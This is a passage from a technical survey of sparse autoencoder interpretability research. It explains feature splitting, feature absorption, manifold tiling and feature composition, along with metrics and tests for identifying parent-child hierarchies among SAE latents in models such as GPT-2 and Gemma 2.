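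In *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of related latents in SAEs trained on text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole document, so the latents describe what a document is about. They also saw splitting in these SAEs, and they suggest that latents form "feature families", hierarchical clusters of related concepts.

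Their method uses a table of how latents fire together, with a row and a column for every latent. If the latents come in families, one can reorder the table to put each family's members next to each other. The large values then form square blocks along the diagonal, with little outside them. The researchers obtained a sparse table of this kind.

*A Geometric View* defines a family as a group of latents that tend to fire together. The narrower latents in a clean split seldom do, so their rows would have almost nothing in common. The paper notes that a family's members may be different aspects of one concept or merely neighbouring concepts. For example, a document about galaxies will often mention telescopes, although neither concept is more general than the other. A block in the table therefore shows which latents belong together but not which is the parent. To identify the parent, one would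 have to find that the general latent fires whenever the specific one does, but not the reverse.

### Tiling a continuous feature

Luo and colleagues think splitting reveals a hierarchy. Another possible explanation is that the network represents a continuous feature, called a feature manifold, which a wider dictionary cuts into smaller pieces. For example, if a network represented the time of day as a position on a circle, a narrow dictionary might have a latent for "morning" and a wide one a latent for each hour, although the network would have only the circle.

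Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each one fired on a shorter arc. The training loss kept falling slightly as the arcs got shorter, and stopped improving only after the SAE had dozens of latents. Broad latents gave way to specific ones as the SAEs got wider, even though the data had no hierarchy.

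Such tiling could use up most of a dictionary. A further latent on a common manifold brings a tiny improvement on many inputs, while a latent for a rare feature brings a large improvement on few. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the error on a feature with n latents falls as 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that get at least one latent grows with the width N only as

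N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, ten times as many latents cover only about 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation with one very common manifold and otherwise discrete features, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real SAEs tile in this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Real features may well vary in strength like this. Heavy tiling should leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but the researchers' measurements on language and vision models were inconclusive.

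*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on how many latents may be active. In its artificial data, a small group of latents described a whole manifold best when about four were active on each input, and did worse with fewer or more. When an SAE fails to capture a manifold this way, its latents can divide it into nearly separate pieces ("shattering"), which looks just like a clean split, or overlap heavily without any small group covering the manifold ("dilution").

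Luo and colleagues report that sibling latents in their feature forest fire on activations that lie close together, and they connect this to "the underlying geometry of conceptual manifolds". Latents that each covered a nearby piece of one continuous feature would also fire on activations that lie close together, so this finding does not favour a tree over a continuous feature.

### Combining independent features

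The other rival explanation is feature composition, in which one latent stands for a combination of independent features. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each shape then needs two active latents. A wider dictionary with nine latents can give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own latent, so only one has to be active, which makes the representation sparser without adding new information.

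This can look like splitting, because the "red" latent seems to divide into "red triangle", "red square" and "red circle", but it is just as accurate to say that "triangle" has split by colour. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, found that SAEs trained on small artificial models learned such combinations instead of the true features at every learning rate and sparsity setting they tried. The problem largely persisted even when 75% of the SAE's inputs contained only one feature.

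In a real network, it is harder to tell whether a combination is an artefact. The 2023 dictionaries for the one-layer model contained over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. The network might add a direction for "the" to a direction for mathematics, in which case a sparse dictionary has merged two features. But adding two directions also adds their effects on the next word. A separate feature for the combination would be useful where accuracy requires a sharper prediction than that sum allows, such as "denominator" after "the". The researchers expected this to be true in some cases.

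### Telling the explanations apart

A reader's comment on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* suggests checking whether the more specific latents fire together. If they often occur in mixtures, as red, green and blue do in a colour, they probably span a shared space. If they rarely occur together, they may be alternatives under a general concept. The test takes little compute, but latents from a shattered manifold would also rarely fire together, so this result would not establish a hierarchy.

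The days of the week show the difficulty. A GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents has one latent for weekday names, while the SAE with 49,152 latents has some for single days and some for several days. The days exclude one another, and "Monday" implies "day of the week", so the broad latent and the single-day latents fit the definition of parent and child. But earlier research found that GPT-2 also arranges the days in a circle, so a latent for several days could be a real intermediate level, like "weekend", or an arbitrary stretch of the circle.

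The activations that fall between two narrow latents could help show whether the latents stand for separate categories or tile a continuous manifold. Separate categories should produce clusters with few points between them, while a manifold should fill the gaps. Retraining the SAE from different starting weights could also help, because real categories should produce the same boundaries each time, while cuts through a continuum could fall anywhere. Boundaries that stayed the same would be evidence against tiling, but changes would prove little because some SAEs are unstable. Widening the dictionary to see whether splitting stops would not be enough, because Michaud and colleagues found that the loss also soon levels off on some manifolds as latents are added.

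One can distinguish a hierarchy from composition by subtracting the general component from a specific latent's direction and checking whether the remainder occurs without the general feature. Subtracting "red" from "red triangle" leaves "triangle", which also occurs with blue and green, whereas subtracting "punctuation mark" from "comma" should leave something that never occurs without punctuation. The check has to cover the network's activations as well as the dictionary's latents, because a wide dictionary may have no separate latent for either remainder.

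## Why does sparsity work against general features?

An ordinary SAE is trained to use few active latents, and when one concept implies another, this works against the more general one. Feature splitting and feature absorption both follow from this. A two-latent dictionary is enough to show how.

### Two ways to describe a comma

Suppose a network represents punctuation with a direction w₁ and adds a second direction w₂ for commas. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activation is w₁ on the 20% of tokens that are punctuation other than commas, w₁ + w₂ on the 10% that are commas, and zero on the rest.

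In a faithful dictionary, one latent points along w₁ and the other along w₂, so a comma activates both. In an absorbed dictionary, the first latent still points along w₁, but the second points along w₁ + w₂ and can represent a comma without the first. SAEs usually keep every direction at length 1, and w₁ + w₂ has length √2, so the second latent must fire with strength √2 to represent the comma.

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
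|---|---|---|
| Active on a comma | both latents, at strength 1 | comma latent only, at strength √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.341 |
| L0 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the absorbed dictionary. In that dictionary, the first latent now means "punctuation, except commas". Its L1 term is lower by 0.1 × (2 − √2), or about 0.059. This difference grows with how often commas occur and is positive whenever they occur at all.

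The encoder can easily produce the gap. If the first latent takes the dot product of the activation with w₁ − w₂ instead of w₁, the result is 1 on other punctuation and 1 − 1 = 0 on a comma.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that training can also reach the absorbed dictionary gradually. They vary a number δ from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbed), with the first latent reading along w₁ − δw₂ and the second pointing along w₂ + δw₁. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and in the comma example the L1 penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 × (2 − δ), which falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3. It ends at 0.3 instead of 0.341 because the proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1. With the length fixed, the penalty for a comma is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls throughout, from 2 to √2, so gradient descent meets no barrier between the faithful dictionary and the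 absorbed one.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they have the same problem. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a comma, the absorbed dictionary uses one of the k latents allowed to be active, while the faithful dictionary uses two. The SAE can then activate another latent to lower its error.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature (the child), present on 5% of inputs, occur only together with another (the parent), present on 25%. The SAE now learned a parent latent that did not fire when the child was present, and a child latent that pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. It still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Since the features' frequencies had not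 changed, the implication between them caused the absorption. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a slightly larger set of features showed the same pattern. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, the parent latent often still fired weakly alongside the child, which the researchers call partial absorption.

### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their general feature because they knew its correct value for every token. "Starts with S" is a parent of "short", because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete the next line for a new word.

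For each letter, they first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activations. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for this model, for the latent closest to each probe. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates, but no SAE classified letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were seldom wrong when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

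One of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the first latent usually did.

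To test whether the model used this component, the researchers ablated individual latents, setting each to zero and measuring how far the correct letter's score dropped relative to the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S component from that latent's direction. The general feature was therefore present on "short", and the model relied on it, even though the latent that seemed to represent it was off.

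### Measuring how often it happens

Chanin and colleagues measure how often this happens with an absorption rate. For each letter, they first collect the main latents, adding another as long as it improves a classifier's accuracy score by more than 0.03. Collecting several latents keeps harmless splits from counting as absorption. In one SAE, for example, capital L and lower-case l had separate latents, which together covered the letter well. Next they find words that the probe classifies correctly even though none of the main latents activate. They count such a word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger ablation effect than any other and that latent's direction has at least a small component along the probe. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

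Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in wider and in sparser SAEs. Both trends fit the comma example. A wider dictionary has more latents for particular words, each of which can fire in place of a general latent, and stronger pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of each replacement. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers.

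Making an SAE narrower or less sparse therefore only partly solves the problem. On average, the letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter.

Absorption also matters for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through its latents. The researchers tried to make Gemma give a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs this often worked, but Gemma's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if other latents represented the first letter of some words.

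The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents take over together or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples by hand, although they report that a range of values gives similar results.

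SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, uses a version of the absorption score that works at every layer. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, this version replaces ablation by directly measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), an absorbing latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's component in that direction. Without ablation, the score is no longer evidence that the model uses the information the latent carries.

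Jin and colleagues measured a score of 0.19 on this version for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token. This means that the main latents missed roughly a fifth of first-letter cases, which other latents captured. Both versions cover only spelling, so the share may be different for animals or punctuation.

### What an optimal dictionary permits

The comma example shows that absorption lowers the loss in one setting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes no assumptions about the data and examines which combinations of latents can occur in any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.

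At an optimum, no small change to the latents can lower the loss. Dorrell derives from this a condition that each latent must meet. For a given latent, the condition concerns only the inputs on which it is off. Each of these inputs defines a point with one coordinate per latent, equal to that latent's activation divided by its average, minus 1. Another point has as its coordinates the negated cosines between the given latent's direction and every direction in the dictionary. In an optimal dictionary, this point must lie inside the convex hull of the others, which is the region they enclose. Roughly, the other latents must still be able to vary over their usual range when the given one is off.

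For two latents the condition is much simpler. Let θ be the angle between their directions. Provided that the two are sometimes off together, it requires

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of the second while the first is off) / (average activation of the second)

In the faithful comma dictionary, the first latent is punctuation and the second is comma. The comma latent fires only when the punctuation latent does, so the right-hand side is 0. The directions are perpendicular, so the left-hand side is 1 and the condition fails. It would hold only if cos θ were 1, which would make the two directions identical. A parent latent and a child latent that fires only when the parent does therefore cannot both be stable, whatever the angle between them.

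The reason is that activations cannot be negative. If the comma latent tilts slightly towards w₁, the punctuation latent can fire less on commas, and the total activation falls. If the child also occurred without its parent, the tilted latent would add unwanted w₁ on those inputs, and no latent could subtract it by firing negatively. When the child always implies the parent, there are no such inputs, so the tilt adds no unwanted w₁.

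The absorbed dictionary passes the test. Its two directions have a cosine of about 0.71, so the left-hand side is 0.29. When the punctuation latent is off, the comma latent reaches √2, ten times its own average of 0.14, so the right-hand side is 10. Swapping the two latents gives a right-hand side of 5.

The other way to reach stability is splitting, in which the dictionary replaces the general latent with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. These categories are mutually exclusive, and Dorrell shows that such categories are stable when their directions are perpendicular and all of them are sometimes off. Absorption also produces exclusive categories, because the general latent then covers only the cases that no specific latent covers, so on this account absorption is a kind of splitting.

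A general latent can also absorb part of a more specific feature that the dictionary leaves out. Dorrell shows that if a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction. This resembles feature hedging, in which a dictionary mixes correlated features because it is too narrow to represent them separately.

### The limit of a very wide dictionary

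*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argued that an L1 penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Dorrell later considered the extreme case. Suppose that an input activates two latents with different directions, and that the dictionary has spare latents. A new latent that points straight at the input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, for the same reason that the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. Repeating this for every input gives an optimal dictionary with one latent per data point.

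Such a dictionary can sometimes have fewer latents, because inputs in the same direction from the SAE's constant vector c can share a latent, and inputs very close to c need none. The comma example has only two such directions, w₁ and w₁ + w₂, and the absorbed dictionary already has a latent for each. Adding latents therefore would not bring back the general latent when the penalty is small.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Jin and colleagues trained their 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, so each latent had to cover thousands of tokens on average. At such widths, repeated splitting may still find real structure. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that increasingly large SAEs on two text-embedding models recovered a growing set of stable features, with some at each level of a hierarchy. Dorrell's result is consistent with this, but it means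 that nothing in the training objective stops the splitting at natural categories, so the finest latents in a wide dictionary need not be the network's basic units.

### Testing the theory on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the two-latent condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on web text at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still with no violations. Dorrell also tested a sample of sets of up to 100 latents and found no violations.

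The condition failed when Dorrell used the SAE on data unlike its training data. Twenty-two pairs of latents violated it on activations from layer 6, and 146 did on activations from layer 4. All of these were strict hierarchies, in which one latent never fired without the other. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations. For example, in English text, a latent for words such as "as" and "like" had almost always fired without a latent for French loan words. On French text, the loan-word latent fired so widely that the other latent never fired without it. The pair's apparent hierarchy came from using the SAE on the wrong language and had no basis in its training data.

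The figure of 14 million pairs may make these results look like stronger support for the theory than they are, because the condition is easy to pass. A pair can pass if the child fires without the parent on a single token, and real latents are noisy. The results rule out perfect nesting among frequent latents but not near-perfect nesting.

Satisfying the two-latent condition also does not show that a dictionary is free of absorption. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial data sets, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, which easily satisfies the condition. The trained SAE still weakened the parent latent by about a third whenever both features were present.

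Dorrell also notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they describe an ideal dictionary with no restriction on the encoder. An ordinary encoder cannot always carry out the split that the theory favours. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that no finite combination of ReLU latents can exactly isolate a set of inputs if the region that the set encloses also contains other inputs. For instance, if commas lay in the middle of the other punctuation marks, no such combination could isolate "punctuation except commas". The theory therefore describes the direction in which training pushes an SAE, but the encoder limits how far the SAE can move in that direction.

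### What a missing general latent means

The sparsity penalty can favour a flat SAE (one with no levels built in) that lacks a reliable latent for punctuation, even when the network represents punctuation in general. The lack of such a latent is therefore little evidence about the network. Dorrell similarly concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

The word "short" is a direct example. The main latent was off, yet the model's answer depended on the initial S.

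After full absorption, a parent latent's encoder points along w₁ − w₂, while its decoder still points along w₁. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help recover the hierarchy from a trained SAE, although they note that the encoder and decoder could also differ for other reasons.

### Reducing absorption without a hierarchy

In the comma example, a penalty on similar directions could prevent absorption, because the two directions have a cosine of 0 in the faithful dictionary and 0.71 in the absorbed one. To do so, the penalty must add more than 0.059λ to the absorbed dictionary's loss, where 0.059 is the reduction in L1 from absorption and λ is the weight of the sparsity term. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) add a penalty of this kind in *OrtSAE*, comparing directions only within blocks of the dictionary to reduce computation.

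*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second SAE on the first one's directions and penalises a different kind of overlap, where a few shared components can rebuild a latent's direction. A latent for "comma plus punctuation" would likely be penalised. The penalty can also apply to a blend of several components, even when no single component is very similar to the blend.

Jin and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is that L1 and TopK apply to each input separately. Neither rule makes the SAE use the same latent for punctuation on every input. Their method therefore adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. It calculates the L2 norm of each latent's activations across the batch, adds the norms of a latent and its nearest neighbour in direction, and multiplies the sum by the square of their cosine, so that the penalty does not apply to unrelated latents.

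In the comma example, averaging over inputs instead of adding, the sum of square roots before multiplying by the squared cosine is √0.3 + √0.1, or about 0.86, for the faithful dictionary and √0.2 + √0.2, or about 0.89, for the absorbed one. It therefore favors the faithful dictionary over the absorbed one, while L1 does the opposite. But a partly absorbed dictionary would score lower than either, at about 0.83. Multiplying by the squared cosine corrects this by reducing the faithful dictionary's penalty to zero. Jin and colleagues' proof that the sum of square roots discourages absorption also holds only under a condition, which 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs met.

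They compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token, averaging over five training runs. The absorption score was 0.191 for plain BatchTopK, 0.082 for OrtSAE and 0.066 for their own method. The difference between OrtSAE and their method is within the variation between runs. A Matryoshka SAE, which builds in an order from general to specific, scored 0.036. Most of the absorption measured here could therefore be removed without building in a hierarchy, but the Matryoshka SAE removed more.

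The remaining absorption was harder to remove. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents, or dropped the weighting by cosine, absorption fell further but reconstruction became much worse. Doubling the penalty's strength also began to harm reconstruction. They warn that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

Whether such penalties suit a real network depends on the geometry of its features. If Park and colleagues are right that a refinement is perpendicular to its parent, and sibling refinements point away from each other, then a penalty on positive cosines doesn't affect a dictionary that matches the true directions. If parents and refinements have positive cosines, the penalty pushes their latents away from the true directions.

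Even when such a penalty succeeds in making the punctuation latent fire on commas together with the comma latent, the penalty does not show which of the two is the parent.

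## How can a true parent and child be told from features that merely fire together?

Researchers look for a hierarchy in an ordinary SAE by running it on a large sample of inputs, recording which latents are active on each, and linking pairs that behave like parent and child. For example, the punctuation latent should be active whenever the comma latent is.

### Drawing links after training

The simplest measure is activation coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the proposed parent is also active:

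coverage = (inputs on which both are active) / (inputs on which the child is active)

Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000 tokens, a punctuation latent is active on 1,200, a comma latent on 500, and both on 480. The punctuation latent covers 96% of the comma latent's activations (480/500), while the comma latent covers only 40% of the punctuation latent's (480/1,200), so the comma latent is the proposed child. If the two were unrelated, the punctuation latent would cover only about 12% of the comma latent's activations, because it is active on 12% of all tokens.

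Checking coverage in both directions helps catch duplicates. If a second comma latent were active on 490 tokens and shared 485 of them with the first, coverage would be at least 0.97 both ways, even though neither latent would be more general.

Masked cosine similarity also accounts for how strongly the latents fire. It is the cosine between two latents' activations, computed only on the tokens where one of them fires. Without this mask, a parent's score with one child would fall because the parent also fires on its other children's tokens. The researchers who first reported feature splitting computed the cosine on each latent's tokens in turn, kept the larger value, and linked pairs above about 0.4. The larger value alone doesn't show which latent is the parent, so later researchers computed the cosine on only one latent's tokens.

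Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the cosine on the tokens where the proposed child fires. The version that did best on their own test of hierarchical pairs ignored firing strength and treated each latent as on or off. The cosine is then the square root of the coverage, or about 0.98 for the comma latent, so both measures rank a child's possible parents in the same order. But their thresholds differ, since a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of only 0.36. When firing strength is included, the measures can diverge. If a child fires at strengths 1 and 3 on two tokens while its parent fires at 3 and 1, the coverage is perfect but the cosine is only 0.6.

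Grandien and colleagues built their graphs with a method from Wittenmayer and colleagues, which weights coverage by the strength of the child's activations. They kept links that scored at least 0.9, then removed top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, which were usually noise, and any latent whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary. They also ignored latents active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because coverage is unreliable for rare latents. For example, a latent that is active on a random 20% of inputs has a 0.8% chance of covering all three activations of a latent that fires only three times. Among 10,000 such rare latents, the more common latent would gain about 80 false children.

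Coverage can also miss true links. After full absorption, the punctuation latent never fires on commas, so its coverage of the comma latent is zero.

### Two false parents

Cao and colleagues found two kinds of false parent in dictionaries of about 24,600 latents for GPT-2 Small. One kind was a latent that was active on about 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning. They call it a "PCA feature" because such latents point roughly along the direction in which the activations vary most. It had perfect coverage of most of the rarer latents that the researchers could interpret, so coverage alone would make it their parent.

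They attribute this to how often the latent fires, but frequency can't fully explain it, because a latent active on a random 20% of tokens would cover only about 20% of each child's activations. The latent came from their Tree SAE, which lets a child fire only when its assigned parent does, so any children assigned to this latent would automatically have had perfect coverage.

The other false parent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Two of the children that coverage assigned to it were special cases of this, but a third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero. Weighting coverage by the child's activation strength would not help, because the parent's activation is the weak one. The problem also occurs in a Matryoshka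 SAE, which, unlike the Tree SAE, doesn't tie a child's firing to its parent's. One unrelated pair there had a coverage of about 0.98.

Ignoring weak parent activations would remove some of these links, but it would also remove true ones, because partial absorption weakens real parents.

### Does the parent help to describe the child?

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires the directions of both latents to contribute to the child's concept. Let d_p and d_c be the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, and let t be the true direction of the child's concept, all with length 1. The score is the smaller of two cosines:

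R = min(t·d_c, t·d_p)

In the earlier comma example, the faithful dictionary's parent and child directions are w₁ and w₂, and t points along w₁ + w₂. Each direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with t, so R is also about 0.71. If the proposed parent were instead a time latent perpendicular to both w₁ and w₂, R would be 0 no matter how high the latent's coverage was.

Since t is unknown in a real network, the researchers train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all others, and use the probe's direction as t. The time latent was much less similar to the probe for the political latent than to the probes for the time latent's two genuine children. The dense latent also matched poorly with the probes for the ten latents it covered best, ranking only within the top 20,000 latents by similarity. For larger tests, the researchers require both the parent and the child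 to be among the five latents most similar to the probe.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself. For a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was more similar to the probe than the time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore use coverage to check that the parent is broad enough and reconstruction to check that the two concepts are related. Coverage is also needed to detect absorption. In the absorbed comma dictionary, R is still 0.71 even though the parent never fires on commas.

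The condition also assumes that the probe finds t, but the probe is trained only to separate commas from everything else, including other punctuation. In the comma example, w₂ alone does this perfectly. A probe along w₂ has a cosine of 0 with the punctuation latent, so the condition would reject the true parent. If t were the average comma activation minus the average of all other activations, the cosine would be about 0.61, so the result depends on how the researchers estimate t. They decided against using the child's encoder for a similar reason: they had shown in a simplified model that training makes it nearly perpendicular to the parent's direction. Their probes evidently kept some of the parent's direction, since the time latent ranked third for "Monday", but other probes might not.

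Shen and colleagues also require the child to add something that its parents lack. On inputs where the child and all its parents are active, they measure

gain = (error with parents only − error with parents and child) / (error with none of them)

A child that duplicates its parent adds nothing and has a gain of zero. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a latent for references to an appellant has parents for the language of appeals, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the child's 484 activations, and the child's gain was 0.06.

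The child was also active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active. It is therefore almost exactly their overlap, as "red triangle" is the overlap of "red" and "triangle". Passing these tests does not show whether a latent is a more specific concept or a composition of independent concepts.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a hierarchy of concepts and give a way to measure each without needing a correct hierarchy for comparison. In the table, p is a parent, c is one of its children, and a is a latent's activation.

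| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: a person can understand each latent | M = Σ a(x)a(y)·sim(x, y) / Σ a(x)a(y), over pairs of images x and y |
| Hierarchical abstractness: a child is more specific than its parent | Share of links with M(p) < M(c) |
| Sibling similarity: a parent's children belong together | Average similarity between the images that activate each pair of siblings |
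| Activation implication: an active child has an active parent | P(p active, given c active) |
| Activation dominance: the parent is at least as strong as the child | P(a_p ≥ a_c, given both active) |
| Frequent refinement: an active parent usually has an active child | P(at least one child active, given p active) |
| Conditional correlation: parent and children get stronger together | Rank correlation between a_p and the strongest child's activation, over inputs with an active child |

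M is the monosemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the latent fires on both. It is high for a latent that fires on images that the image model represents similarly. It only approximates interpretability, because similar images don't always share something a person could name.

Abstractness uses the same score, M, to measure how specific a latent is. In a test on ImageNet's own classes instead of latents, the child was more specific than the parent on 94% of links, so the measure works when category membership is accurate. But a noisy latent that fires on unrelated images also has a low M, so it can look like a general concept. A noisy parent therefore raises the abstractness score, and a noisy child lowers it.

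Sibling similarity compares the average embeddings of the 20 images that activate each sibling most strongly. Near-duplicate latents score highest, so the researchers also divide the number of inputs that activate both siblings by the number that activate at least one. In one Matryoshka SAE with 6,144 latents, about 1,700 had a ratio above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

Activation implication is just activation coverage. A high score is therefore no extra evidence for a graph that contains only links with high coverage.

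The dominance test assumes that an activation measures the strength of the evidence for a concept. Any evidence for a tennis serve should also be evidence for tennis, so the parent should fire at least as strongly as the child. Grandien and colleagues expect this to hold only on average, since a photograph can clearly show an egg without showing whether it's a chicken's. But in an SAE, activations are also lengths along directions. If a network's animal direction has length 3 and its mammal refinement has length 4, the features in a faithful dictionary will fire at 3 and 4 on mammals and fail the test every time. A low dominance score is therefore weak evidence against a hierarchy.

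Frequent refinement measures whether any child is active when the parent is active. Luo and colleagues instead average the probability that each child is active when its parent is, and treat higher values as better. This penalises parents with many children. If five mutually exclusive children divide a parent's activations equally, the average is only 0.2, while the refinement score is 1. A low refinement score can still mean that the dictionary lacks some children, or that the parent often occurs in a general form.

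### Soft absorption

Conditional correlation can reveal a problem that coverage misses. Suppose the comma component varies in strength, so that the activation is w₁ + s·w₂, and the punctuation latent reads along w₁ − 0.3w₂. As s rises through 1, 2 and 3, the comma latent fires more strongly, but the punctuation latent falls from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.1. Coverage is still perfect, but the correlation is −1. This is soft absorption, in which a parent latent's activation weakens as its child's grows, although both are active. If s reaches 4, the parent switches off completely, which is ordinary, or hard, absorption.

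Grandien and colleagues use a rank correlation because they require only that the two activations rise together, not in proportion. In their tests on image models, the average correlation was positive for every type of SAE with a graph to measure, but each type had many parents with negative correlations. Soft absorption is therefore common, although hard absorption also lowers the correlation, because the calculation includes inputs on which the parent is off.

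A correlation near zero is hard to interpret because it can occur even when nothing is wrong. In a faithful version of the example, the punctuation latent fires at 1 however strong the comma component is, so the two activations are uncorrelated.

Absorption matters more for steering a model through a parent latent than for exploring a map of concepts. Steering requires the parent to be active whenever its children are, while exploration mainly requires interpretable latents and sensible links.

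### Judges, user studies and known taxonomies

None of these measures directly tests what the latents mean. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-Max, judge 5,000 random parent–child pairs. For each latent, they gave it the ten passages with the highest activations and five more sampled in proportion to activation, with the activating words marked. The model then answered whether one concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other and gave its confidence.

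Such a judge should reject the link between time and politics, because the strongest examples for the two latents have nothing in common. But the prompt did not specify which latent was the proposed parent or require the judge to decide, so the judge could accept a link with the parent and child reversed. The judge could also miss absorption. Because a comma is a punctuation mark, the judge might accept a link between the punctuation and comma latents even if the punctuation latent never fires on commas.

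A language-model judge is therefore best used alongside tests based on activations. Shen and colleagues used both. They blinded the judge, wrote the labels in advance, and counted a link as valid only if it also predicted unseen activations and the child added something beyond its parents. In their graph, 99.75% of the single-parent links tested predicted unseen activations, but the judge accepted only about 77%. Latents can evidently fire together reliably without a clear hierarchical relation in meaning.

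People can also judge whether a parent and its children belong together in meaning. Wittenmayer and colleagues assessed their graphs with a user study, and Grandien and colleagues noticed that a parent for birds in flight in one of their graphs had children that included images of the moon and of plants. But a user study can cover only a small part of a graph with thousands of links, and people may reject a link that accurately reflects the network. For example, a dictionary for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under one parent. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the word "pool" in the captions, so the grouping probably describes CLIP well even though it is a poor taxonomy of objects.

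Agreement with a known taxonomy, such as the ImageNet hierarchy that Olson and colleagues used, supports a parent-child link, but disagreement may only mean that the network groups things differently.

Artificial data avoids this problem because its links are built in. Shen and colleagues built a data set with 24 features, a third of them with no parent, a third with one and a third with two. They also prepared 32 false links for each method to reject. Some joined features that were merely correlated, some presented a more distant ancestor as a parent, and others left out one of a child's two parents. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features, but recovering the features does not by itself identify the links between them. Success on such data does not show that a method will work on the noisier latents of a real network.

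### Which controls does a claim need?

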